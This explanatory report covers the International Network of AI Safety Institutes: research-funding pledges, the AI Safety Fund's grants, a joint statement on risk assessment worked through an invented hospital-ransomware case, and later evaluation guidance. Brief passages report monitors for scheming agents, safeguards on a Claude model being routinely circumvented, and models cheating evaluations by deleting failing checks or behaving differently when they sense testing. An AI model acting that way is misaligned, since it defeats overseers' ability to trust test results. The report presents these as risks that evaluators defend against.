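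### Knight and Omidyar

The Knight Foundation promised $3 million for scholarship "aligned with" the agenda. This is a loose condition, since a grant can meet it even if the recipient has never heard of the agenda.

Two Knight grants from the first half of 2025 show how hard it is to match grants to the $3 million. In February, the foundation gave University of Florida researchers $918,000 to study why people seek out inaccurate information online (University of Florida, *UF Researchers Awarded $918,000 Knight Foundation Grant*, 2025). Public trust is one of the agenda's topics, so this grant could account for nearly a third of the $3 million. But the project covers demand for any inaccurate information, including false stories written by people, and Knight had funded studies of news audiences long before the agenda was drafted.

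The other grant supported *AI, Authorship, and the Public Interest* (2025), a call for research proposals issued in May by Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work widely read. The call concerns what AI means for authorship. That subject is closest to copyright, which the members left out of the agenda.

Searches found no public record of a grant that Knight presented as part of its $3 million, or that the Omidyar Network presented as part of its $250,000. In October 2025, Omidyar became co-chair of a coalition of ten foundations, which it introduced in *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (Omidyar Network, 2025). The coalition's five-year programme covers the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. The programme is so much larger than the $250,000 pledge that a search for Omidyar's spending on AI mostly leads to it, but it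 is a separate commitment with much wider aims.

Without a public record of the grants, neither Knight's nor Omidyar's pledge can count as evidence that the agenda led to funding for its topics. The missing record does not show that either broke a promise, because foundations do not have to report their grants to the Network, and a quarter of a million dollars could have gone to a single organisation without any announcement.

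### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund's $1 million is easier to trace than the other pledges because the fund issues open calls and names its grantees.

Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* dates the fund to October 2023 and puts its size at more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum as an industry body, paid into the fund along with philanthropic partners such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran it at first. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, lists the priorities for later rounds as finding safety-critical risks in frontier models, assessing ways to address them, and putting mitigations in place, without singling out synthetic content.

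The fund's first call after the San Francisco meeting did not include it either. UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund Awards* (2024), a notice to the university's researchers dated 5 December, lists only biosecurity and cybersecurity.

The call that did include it opened on 16 December 2024 and closed on 31 January 2025. The title of AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) is "AI Agent Verification and Evaluation". AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as running code or dealing with other software. Four of the call's five themes are about them:

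- identity systems that let others verify which agent they are dealing with
- records of how an organisation deploys and modifies its agents
- ways of detecting unexpected behaviour
- methods for overseeing agents as they become more autonomous

The fifth theme, "synthetic media authentication", follows the Network's outline closely. The fund asked for benchmarks that test the security, robustness, privacy and fairness of "digital content transparency techniques", the members' own term. It also asked how well watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints withstand removal, tampering and forgery in images, audio, video and text. The fund evidently drew on the outline, but its call did not mention the Network or the $1 million.

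The fund also judged proposals by criteria written for the other four themes. Reviewers were to score a proposal's impact by whether it would improve the security of protocols for interacting with AI agents and help evaluate agents' safety and security. A team that wanted to measure how many C2PA records survive an upload to a social network would have fit the fifth theme exactly but could have claimed almost no impact under these criteria. The fund described eligible projects as technical research on evaluating agents and improving the infrastructure around them. Read strictly, that excluded social scientists, whose work the outline had encouraged.

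The synthetic media theme in the December call also doesn't match the pledge. In November, the fund promised to focus on safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of AI models, which sounds most like the outline's third priority, keeping models from producing harmful content. The theme belongs to the first priority, testing existing transparency techniques. Both are legitimate parts of the agenda, but applicants could not have used the call to propose a study of concept erasing, for example.

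Later descriptions of this call differ. fundsforNGOs, a site that lists funding opportunities, reproduced its text under the name "AI Agent Evaluation and Synthetic Content Program". An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* then described the round as cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents. A year after the fundsforNGOs listing, the Forum used nearly the same name as that site had. In a copy of the Forum's announcement in Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum*, that name links to a file with the same name as the agent call, so there seems to have been no separate call for synthetic content.

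While the fund was choosing grantees, its manager, the Meridian Institute (2025), announced on 12 May that it would wind down by the end of September and lay off most of its staff. Its leaders blamed a shrinking supply of work, a difficult climate for American non-profits, and recent shifts in policy. The Forum, which had earlier stressed that Meridian administered the money independently, then took over the fund directly. Losing that separation is a real drawback for research on whether AI companies' safeguards work, since four of the companies that paid for the fund also founded the Forum.

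On 11 December 2025, more than ten months after the call closed, the Forum announced 11 grants totaling over $5 million, chosen from more than 100 proposals. None of the titles mentions synthetic content, watermarks, provenance or deepfakes. Most of the grants concern biological threats, cyberattacks, or the monitoring and control of agents. For example, Apollo Research is building monitors for agents that scheme, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. The only title with the word "detection" is the California Institute of Technology's, for a project on detecting biological threats.

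A project may address synthetic content even if its title doesn't mention it. FAR.AI's grant, for example, is for "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models", and such a project could test safeguards that also keep models from producing abusive content. The pledge is also broadly worded. It covers reducing "risks to security and public safety from model outputs", and a model's instructions for making a pathogen are a model output. The fund could therefore argue that several of the 11 grants honour the pledge. But if the pledge is read that broadly, it had little to do with the Network members' concerns about synthetic content.

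The design and timing of the call are the more likely explanation. It looked like a call about agents and scored proposals on agents, and researchers had six and a half weeks to answer it, including the winter holidays. Few specialists in watermarking may have applied, and those who did were at a disadvantage. The proposals on synthetic media may also have been weak, and the Forum has not said how many there were. The average grant was about $450,000, so the $1 million would have paid for roughly two projects. Reserving two places for the fifth theme, with its own criteria, would have clearly kept the promise.

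The Forum may still fund a benchmark for removing and forging watermarks. It plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security, and such a benchmark would fit that description reasonably well.

### Would one fund have done better?

The UK's institute has since started a shared fund on a different subject. Its Alignment Project pays for research on how to build AI systems that do what people intend and remain under human control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and grew to £27 million as new partners joined. The Canadian institute was among the first backers, and the Australian one joined later. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropies, and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million.

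All of these backers rely on one selection process. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants worked with its staff to improve their plans and budgets before outside experts and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals. Sixty projects, about one in 13 applications, received money, and the institute published the complete list.

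Canada and Australia contributed to a common fund for alignment but never set one up for the agenda they had led.

Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues had argued for joint funding, mainly to support a secretariat and working groups. Shared money would let the Network run without relying on the British and American institutes, and would let members who could not pay their own way take part. They suggested starting with voluntary contributions and perhaps later using a formula based on the size of each economy.

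The best argument for pooling research grants is that someone would have had to look at the whole agenda. With six separate budgets, each donor can reasonably pick what it cares about most. South Korea had an urgent problem with sexual deepfakes, so its agencies paid for detectors. CSIRO's known work is also on detectors. Nobody was responsible for noticing that no donor was funding research on the effects of labels in poorer countries, or on text detectors that wrongly flag second-language writers' work as AI-generated. The managers of a common fund can still neglect such topics, but they can see the gap and address it.

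A common fund would also have produced a list of awards showing what the money paid for. The Alignment Project's backers, for example, can point to 60 projects. Five of the six San Francisco donors have not publicly tied any project to their pledges. The sixth, the AI Safety Fund, can point only to grants whose connection with the subject is doubtful.

However, a common fund might have raised much less than $11 million, because some donors might have given less or nothing. USAID had to spend its money on work in partner countries, and South Korea wanted its share to go through its own institute. A government that pays for research on a crime wave at home also has to answer to its own parliament, which may object if a committee of ten members chooses to fund a project on metadata instead.

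Running a selection process also takes staff. The UK's institute was large enough to build one with several stages. The Network had nothing comparable, and a new body to distribute $11 million could have spent much of its first year writing rules.

Pooling funds also brings industry money closer to decisions about research. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Adan and colleagues accepted that companies and philanthropies might sponsor particular projects, but only if the Network had stronger rules on transparency. The conflict of interest is fairly direct for synthetic content, because much of the research agenda is checking whether the companies' own watermarks and safeguards work.

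Neither separate budgets nor a pooled fund is clearly more reliable. When the US government dismantled USAID, the other five donors could carry on because their budgets were separate. A pool with many contributors can also survive the loss of one, but it depends on its manager, as the AI Safety Fund's grantees found when Meridian, which managed the fund, ran out of money.

The AI Safety Fund complicates the case for pooling in another way. Companies and philanthropies pooled their money in it, published calls and used one review process. This produced a clear public record of grants, but they were on other subjects. Keeping the money on synthetic content would have required a reserved sum and criteria that fitted the topic.

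Members can also cooperate on a smaller scale. *AI for Deepfake Detection* announces a joint call by AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, and IITP for detectors that work on content with different linguistic and cultural characteristics. Each government could study this problem better with the other's help, and they needed no secretariat to work together. The call has no stated connection to the San Francisco pledges, but several such arrangements could have covered much of the agenda.

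Because so little money was involved, separate budgets with a shared register would probably have been better. Each donor would have kept control of its money and reported the recipient, amount and agenda topic of every grant. The register could have been a spreadsheet, and when the members met in Vancouver, they could have used it to see which of their fifteen topics still had no funding.

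## What does the joint statement on risk assessment say?

In the joint statement, the members say that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The European Commission calls the statement a "technical document", although it contains no formula, test or procedure. Unlike the research agenda, the statement was complete when the members met in San Francisco, and it needed no funding.

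The members define these words only in general terms, so the next six headings illustrate them with an invented case, in which all the numbers are also invented. A developer wants to release a model that writes and runs code well. Staff at a national AI safety institute fear it will help novices break into hospital networks, lock the files and demand a ransom.

### Actionable

An actionable assessment helps someone decide what to do about a risk. The members outline a mechanism with four parts:

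1. Choose the risk domains that deserve attention, by criteria such as how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how well society could withstand it.
2. Set a risk tolerance in advance.
3. Tie levels of risk to particular measures.
4. Describe scenarios in which the risk would reach the tolerance.

In the illustration, the institute chooses ransomware attacks on hospitals. They can delay urgent treatment, criminals already carry them out, and many of the country's hospitals have old software and poor backups. The institute then sets its tolerance as a limit on the extra damage that the model is expected to cause:

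| Extra expected damage per year | Measures |
|---|---|
| Under $2 million | Ordinary release |
| $2 million to $10 million | Release with safeguards against hacking requests, and monitoring of accounts |
| Over $10 million | No release until the developer has reduced the risk |

Setting the limits before seeing the results makes it harder to choose convenient ones afterwards. Other industries have done this for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

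The institute still needs an estimate to compare with its limits. It could borrow a method from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, who split the risk of a cyberattack into four factors. In simplified form:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

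| | Without the model | With the model | With the model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 240 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Damage per successful attack | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $5 million | $24 million | $9 million |
| Increase | | $19 million | $4 million |

The model far exceeds the tolerance without safeguards but falls in the middle band with them, so the developer can release it and monitor accounts. For the fourth part of the mechanism, the institute might describe an untrained person who uses the model to get from one stolen password to a hospital's locked patient records.

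Real estimates are much less certain. Murray and colleagues built nine such models and linked the factors to AI systems' scores on two sets of hacking tasks. Nine security experts made estimates for one model in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time increased the risk, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

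Uncertainty could change the outcome in the illustration. If experts put the probability of success with safeguards between 2% and 5%, the increase lies between $2.2 million and $13 million, and the upper figure is over the limit. Someone has to decide whether the limit applies to the central estimate or the worst plausible one. Koessler and colleagues treat how to handle uncertainty as a value judgement, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how much to spend on reducing risk. The members give no guidance on these choices.

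They also leave open what to compare the model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers use different baselines when they estimate how much risk a model adds. Suppose models already on the market have raised the expected damage from $5 million to $23 million. Against the $23 million baseline, the new model adds only $1 million even without safeguards, and qualifies for ordinary release. A long series of models could pass this way while the total damage kept rising.

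Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, then use it to help choose a capability threshold, and rely mainly on the capability threshold. A capability threshold is a test result that triggers safeguards. In the illustration, 300 attackers making eight attempts each would cause $10 million of extra damage if 2.5% of the attempts succeeded. If experts think a model that solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks would let novices succeed in 2.5% of their attempts, the institute can set the capability threshold at 30%, a score that testers can measure directly.

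Most companies already use capability thresholds, but Murray and colleagues object that these companies don't measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Deriving the capability threshold from a risk threshold would partly answer this objection.

### Transparent

The members want methods and results to be open so that outsiders can see how an assessor reached a conclusion. They accept that the details will depend on the risk, who assesses it and how sensitive the information is.

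The institute in the illustration could publish its three bands, its formula, the range of expert estimates and its decision. It would withhold the prompts that led the model to break into a test network and the names of the hospital systems that were easiest to attack.

Some of what it keeps back could still go to other institutes. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the British and American institutes share standards for evaluation and risk management with the whole Network by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and results for released models, and by default would not share results for unreleased ones. She notes that even a risk estimate can be sensitive, because evidence that a model is useful for a crime may encourage criminals to obtain it.

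### Comprehensive

The members want assessors to use several methods rather than rely on a test score alone, consider a broad range of existing and potential harms, and connect their estimates to what would happen once people use the system on a large scale.

The institute could therefore give volunteers with no hacking experience a practice network to attack, half using the model and half using an ordinary search engine. Security specialists would try to get around the safeguards. The institute would use police records to help establish the baseline. It would also check for other harms, such as by testing whether the model writes convincing scam emails.

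The members also want estimates to be falsifiable. The estimate with safeguards implies 36 successful attacks by novices per year (240 × 6 × 2.5%). If investigators count far more than that after the release, the institute will know that something in its estimate was wrong.

This aspect could cause confusion because the members want assessors to consider how AI might help solve major problems, including by advancing the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It is clearer to leave benefits out of the risk estimate and consider them when deciding how much risk to accept, as Koessler and colleagues do. If hospitals use the model to repair their own networks, fewer attacks succeed, and the estimate should include that reduction. But the model's value for medical research does not make attacks less likely, and including it could make a dangerous model look safe.

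### Multistakeholder

The members want people from industry, civil society, academia and government to contribute to the assessment and help interpret its results. They want engineers to work with social scientists and specialists in the relevant risk, and they also want to include people the risk may directly affect.

Computer scientists can measure how well a model attacks a network, but criminologists and the police know more about how many people would try such an attack. Hospital managers can say how long their wards could keep working with paper records. Patients might object to the risk tolerance itself, because a limit set in dollars gives little weight to delayed surgery.

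Consultation can be much narrower than this. The Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a session on testing and risk assessment for the American institute's leadership and staff before the San Francisco meeting. The participants were experts in AI research, safety and governance. The members' wording allows this kind of consultation, since they ask only that assessors consider stakeholders' views, and they give nobody a right to block a decision.

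### Iterative

The members say assessors should repeat their work at regular intervals throughout development and before release, and keep monitoring the system afterwards. They do not specify an interval. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that company policies typically schedule evaluations at similar stages: during training, before deployment and after it.

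The institute in the illustration assesses the model once during training, again before release, and every six months after that. At the first review after release, it finds that someone has connected the model to a program that searches the internet for poorly protected hospitals. Attempts per attacker have risen from 6 to 15 per year, and successful attacks from 36 to 90. The extra damage is now $17.5 million, well over the tolerance, although the model has not changed. The members included interaction with other deployed systems among the things to monitor with problems like this in mind.

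### Reproducible

Other evaluators should be able to repeat an assessment and check it. This is difficult. NIST reports that even small differences in method could affect the results of the Network's earlier pilot test on Llama 3.1.

The number of attempts allowed, for example, can determine whether a model crosses the institute's capability threshold of 30%. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving each hacking task in a single attempt. A team that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 10%, while an equally competent team that allows ten independent attempts will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The institute therefore has to record the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the exact version tested.

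The judgements that turn a score into a risk are harder to reproduce. Murray and colleagues also had language models play security experts, and the models predicted a lower total risk than the human experts did. An institute could repeat the hacking test perfectly and still reach a different conclusion with a different panel of experts.

### How firm is the wording?

The members use "should" for all six qualities, but most of what they describe under "actionable" is optional. Assessments "may target" priority domains, and risk tolerance "can be defined in advance", so an institute that never sets a tolerance can still claim to follow the statement.

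Under the joint statement, assessments should also be transparent "to the greatest extent possible" and reproducible "to the extent possible", and assessors should address risks across a system's life "as appropriate". These qualifications are reasonable, since nobody would want an institute to publish working attack methods. But the assessor decides what was possible and does not have to explain the decision. Asking assessors to list what they left out, and why, would have protected secrets equally well and made the qualifications harder to abuse.

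The statement's broadest qualification leaves members free to assess risks in their own way, "in line with international and domestic frameworks". This let the EU sign the same text as countries with no comparable law. It also means that a member can follow its domestic policy where that conflicts with one of the aspects.

The joint statement also leaves most tasks unassigned, such as carrying out an assessment or defining a domain. A developer, an institute or an outside evaluator could do them, and each might set a very different tolerance. In the illustration, the institute sets the limit, but the text would also allow the developer to set it.

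The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes set no requirements in the joint statement, although an unvalidated summary in the policy database AGORA states that the text "requires" assessments to have the six qualities.

### What the members left out

Five things are missing that would have made the statement easier to apply:

- Named risk domains. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), all ten members had already named two, chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of oversight. CSIS had also suggested that the Network list the specific risks it would test.
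- Numerical thresholds. The members give no figure for an acceptable risk, not even as an example.
- Duties on developers. No company has to assess anything, share a result or admit a tester.
- A timetable. NIST introduced the statement as "including a plan" for bringing the members' approaches together, but the text has no steps or dates.
- A rule on release. The members do not say when a developer should hold a system back.

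The most surprising omission is the thresholds, because the same governments had promised in Seoul to work on them. The members list the earlier initiatives their statement builds on, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Statement of Intent, but they do not name the ministerial statement that contains the promise.

The lack of a release rule also contrasted with views expressed around the meeting. Raimondo had argued there against releasing unsafe models, and TIME reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported mandatory testing. That same week, the British and American institutes reported that testers could routinely circumvent the safeguards on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The joint statement includes no method for deciding whether such a finding should delay a release.

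### Where the six aspects conflict

Making a test reproducible conflicts with keeping its details secret. To repeat the hospital test, a second team needs the tasks and the techniques that brought out the model's hacking ability. Thurnherr warns that a leak of this material could help criminals bring out the same ability. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and Adan and colleagues thought companies might be less willing to volunteer their models for testing if an institute shared the results with others.

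The institute could let one trusted partner repeat the test in confidence, then publish whether the two results agreed. The members' wording permits this, though they do not suggest it. Even then, the public would have to trust both institutes, and a partner that copied the method exactly might repeat its mistakes. Thurnherr makes a similar point about research in general and argues that some duplication is useful when a field is young.

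An assessment can also be too broad to produce a usable result. A small institute cannot estimate every harm from a general-purpose model, consult everyone the model affects and repeat the work twice a year. The members partly solve this by allowing assessors to concentrate on priority domains. A sensible institute would survey many harms briefly and study a few in detail. It would then have to publish a list of the harms it had set aside, because readers might otherwise assume that a low risk estimate for hospital attacks applied to the whole model.

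### How it compares with the companies' promises

The members cite the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul as one of the foundations of their statement. On most points, the companies had promised more than the governments later did:

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Joint statement, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The companies that signed | Unspecified |
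| Thresholds | Companies will set them and explain how | Assessors can set a tolerance in advance |
| Examples of unacceptable risk | Companies will give specific ones | Scenarios are optional |
| If mitigations cannot keep the risk within limits | Companies will not develop or deploy the system | No rule |
| Deadline | Safety frameworks by the Paris summit | None |
| Sensitive information | Companies will share more detail with trusted actors, including home governments, as appropriate | Handling should take account of safety, privacy and commercial interests |

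AGORA's copy shows that the companies also agreed that it should be possible to check whether they had crossed a threshold. The governments' statement has no equivalent sentence about tolerances.

The joint statement goes further than the companies' commitments in some ways. The members ask for assessments that others can reproduce, which the companies had not promised. They also want the people at risk to have a voice, whereas the companies had agreed only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

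Both documents are voluntary, and the firmer promises produced mixed results. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks from at least ten of the original 16 companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed frameworks from twelve developers and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Precise wording in the joint statement would therefore have helped outsiders check compliance, but would not have guaranteed it.

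### Was the agreement worth having?

The best case for the statement starts from its separation of assessing risk from deciding how much to accept. Institutes in different countries should be able to agree on how likely a model is to help someone attack a hospital, because that is a question of evidence. How much of that risk to accept is a political decision, which Thurnherr, like Adan and colleagues, thinks the Network need not make. On this view, leaving out numbers was a deliberate and sensible choice.

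CSIS had said that such an agreement could let regulators measure safety in the same way while each set its own threshold, as they do for cars and aircraft. A company would then not have to prove its product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. Getting ten governments with very different laws to endorse the same qualities was a reasonable first step, especially when the recent American election had made the future of the US institute uncertain.

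But the six aspects do not yet give institutes a common way to measure risk. Two institutes could follow all of them and still produce results that nobody could compare, if one estimated expected damage in dollars and the other reported a score on a set of tasks. The aspects were also easy to agree on, since no government was likely to oppose assessments that were transparent, broad and repeatable. The members committed themselves to "building on" the six aspects and said this "may involve" joint assessments, so a member that did nothing further would not clearly have broken its commitment.

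The statement was useful mainly as a list of questions to ask anyone who publishes a risk assessment, such as how much risk they decided to tolerate and when they decided. To turn it into a common method, the members would have had to choose one domain, agree on a unit of harm and a baseline, and have several institutes assess the same model separately. Each government could still have set its own risk tolerance.

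## What did the Network do with the two tracks after 2024?

After San Francisco, the Network put most of its effort into testing. The July 2025 research agenda is the last publication on synthetic content that the Australian, British and American governments mention in their accounts of later meetings, and they mention no successor to the joint statement on risk assessment.

### Paris and Vancouver

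The members had hoped to bring common principles on synthetic content, including best practices, to the Paris summit in February 2025. The research agenda they published five months later lists what researchers still need to find out. It does not tell companies and governments what to do about synthetic content now, as principles would.

None of the three governments' accounts mentions the principles, or the roadmap that NIST had announced for aligning the members' approaches to risk assessment. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute calls the July 2026 guidance the Network's first best practice document. The Network therefore does not seem to have published the best practices planned for Paris, though the members may have circulated drafts among themselves.

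In July 2025, the Network's directors met in Vancouver, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. For the meeting, the Network published the agenda on synthetic content and the results of its third joint testing exercise, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department lists no paper on risk assessment.

The exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led one part, on fraud and the leakage of sensitive information. The UK led the other, on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the purpose as building better, shared ways to test agents.

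This work was close to what a common risk assessment would need, since several institutes were working on the same dangers at the same time. But they wanted to improve their testing methods, and estimating how many frauds or cyberattacks agents might cause would have been a further project. The fraud tests did not continue the work on synthetic content either, because they examined how agents behave, while the synthetic content agenda deals with material that deceives people.

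### A new name and a narrower purpose

The US centre hosted the next meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The UK government announced the new name on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and said the change reflected the members' evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement mentioned neither synthetic content nor risk assessment, and it used the word "safety" only in the Network's old name.

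The four priorities in the 2024 mission statement were research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The new name fits testing and guidance best. The British government also gave a different reason for the work, public trust, which its announcement presented mainly as a condition for people and businesses to adopt AI. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Network's mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress".

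The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time. Its government described the role loosely, as helping to shape the members' efforts, and claimed no authority over the other nine. In practice, the coordinator seems to have mostly got documents written. In February 2026, the British institute promised to lead the drafting of more detailed best practices that year, and the members completed them by July.

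The Network dropped "safety" from its name after the US institute had done so in June 2025 and the British one had become the AI Security Institute. The American change may well have influenced the Network, since the US centre hosted the meeting where the members confirmed the new name, but the British announcement doesn't mention it.

The US government gave its own account two months later in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST wrote that the US centre takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. The British government, by contrast, had spoken of unlocking AI's benefits for everyone.

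These different aims can lead to the same technical work. A government that wants other countries to test AI by American methods can support the same guide to running tests as one that wants the public to trust AI. The two would find it harder to agree on when a test result should stop a company from releasing a model.

### The consensus of February 2026

On 13 February 2026, shortly before the India AI Impact Summit, the Network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions from the San Diego discussions. They appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and said it concerned automated evaluations, a narrower subject than the UK AISI text suggests.

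The areas of consensus concern evaluations, and the six qualities in the joint statement concern risk assessments, so they don't match exactly. The table pairs each quality with the nearest areas:

| Risk assessments, 2024 | Nearest areas of consensus on evaluations, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Actionable | Partly: clear objectives; headline findings that non-specialists can understand |
| Transparent | Openness about methods and choices; a separate description of each evaluation |
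| Comprehensive | Partly: results that hold outside the test; attention to different languages and cultures |
| Multistakeholder | None |
| Iterative | None |
| Reproducible | Enough detail for others to replicate the results |

The members also agreed on two practical matters outside the six qualities. Evaluators should decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly. They should also check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did, even when they have little money.

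Leaving out repeated assessment matters because a system's risk can change while its test scores stay the same, as in the hypothetical ransomware case used earlier to illustrate the joint statement. An evaluator could follow all eight areas of consensus and never reassess the model after its release.

Consultation is also missing. The members want evaluators to consider other languages and cultures, but a tester can translate questions into Swahili without asking anyone in Kenya which failures would hurt them. The members did consult researchers and companies in San Diego.

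A list of what makes a good test doesn't need to cover everything that makes a good risk assessment. The missing qualities would matter less if the members had continued their risk assessment work in a separate document.

### Does a test need a risk model?

A risk model is an account of how the thing an evaluator measures could lead to harm. For the ransomware case, it might link an AI model's score on hacking tasks to the number of novices who could break into a network with the model's help, and then to the number of hospitals that would lose access to their records. Without such an account, the score measures only how well the AI model did on the tasks.

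One open question the members listed was whether evaluations should use risk models. UK AISI reports that, at their best, risk models tie evaluations to concrete scenarios instead of abstract capabilities. But people at the meeting pointed out that some evaluations, such as tests on public benchmarks, do not measure risk.

Both points are right, and a sensible rule would combine them. A company choosing a model to summarise contracts needs to know how accurate the summaries are, and it doesn't need a theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe. But anyone who presents a test result as evidence of danger or safety should have to explain how the result supports that claim. The members had come close to requiring this in the joint statement, under "comprehensive".

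The other open questions were what evaluators should prioritise, what they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.

The members planned to continue in India, where they would compare lessons, try their approaches on real-world uses and agree on priorities for the next phase. The British account of the Seoul meeting five months later mentions the questions from February but no publication from India.

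### The guidance of July 2026

The members met in Seoul in July 2026, again alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and companies and civil society groups joined them. They completed their guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), at about the same time. It is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not develop) and covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

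Suppose a health ministry hires a testing firm to find out how well a language model answers pharmacists' questions about drug interactions. Under the guidance, the firm would work roughly as follows:

1. It writes down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure, including what it leaves out, such as questions about dosage.
2. It surveys existing benchmarks and reads some of the questions. It rejects any that all good models already answer almost perfectly, and checks whether the questions may have been in the models' training data.
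3. It fixes the scoring rules and uses the same ones for every model. It may adjust the prompts for each model if it wants to know the best each can do.
4. It tries out prompts and settings on one part of the questions and keeps another part for the final test.
5. It starts with small runs to find mistakes, then runs the full test and keeps complete records.
6. It reads transcripts, especially of failures, and has people check a sample of the automatic grades.

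The fourth step prevents what the members call one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If the firm tries 20 prompts and reports the highest score, the winning prompt will have done well partly by luck, so the firm can only measure how good it is by testing it on new questions. The members suggest setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

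Using only some of the questions for the final test makes the score less precise. If the benchmark has 500 questions and the firm keeps 120 for the final test, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 120), or about 3.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is then about 7 points either way, compared with 3.5 points for all 500 questions. The members note that the split percentages are only a rule of thumb, because the number of questions in each part is what matters.

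Much of the advice is to record whatever could change a result. Evaluators should report the number of attempts, which made a large difference in the ransomware illustration, and how they combined the results. They should also record how much computation the model could spend on reasoning, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers it ran on. Some providers run a compressed version of a model that is cheaper but less capable, so two teams can test what looks like the same model and get different scores.

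The members also warn about two problems that make a score misleading even when it is calculated correctly. First, a model may find a shortcut, such as looking up the answers online or deleting a check that its code fails. Evaluators can cut off internet access and use software to search the transcripts for cheating. Second, a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Some models mention this in their transcripts, but others may notice without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure that.

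The guidance is much more practical than the joint statement, and an evaluator could apply most of it immediately. It achieves this partly by leaving a great deal out. As the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarises, it doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also excludes:

- attempts to get around a model's safeguards
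- tests of agents
- assessments that need an expert in the field
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- studies of how much a model helps people do something
- open-world evaluations, a new kind of test that is still taking shape.

Most of the evidence in the ransomware case would fall outside these limits, so the guidance would help the institute only with the score on the hacking tasks. The Network mentions risk assessment in passing, saying that evaluators might report the worst result instead of the average for that purpose.

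The members say they may address the excluded subjects later. They also recommend that evaluators combine several kinds of test. UK AISI reports that further guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

The guidance is also based mainly on American technical work, although the United States had not supported the synthetic content agenda a year earlier. The members refer readers to a NIST draft for more detail at almost every stage, and describe their own text as a complement to it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* had invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026.

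### What Singapore, Canada and France added

Several members also published their own papers on the open questions. These papers return to some of the qualities that the consensus had left out, but they are not agreed positions of the Network.

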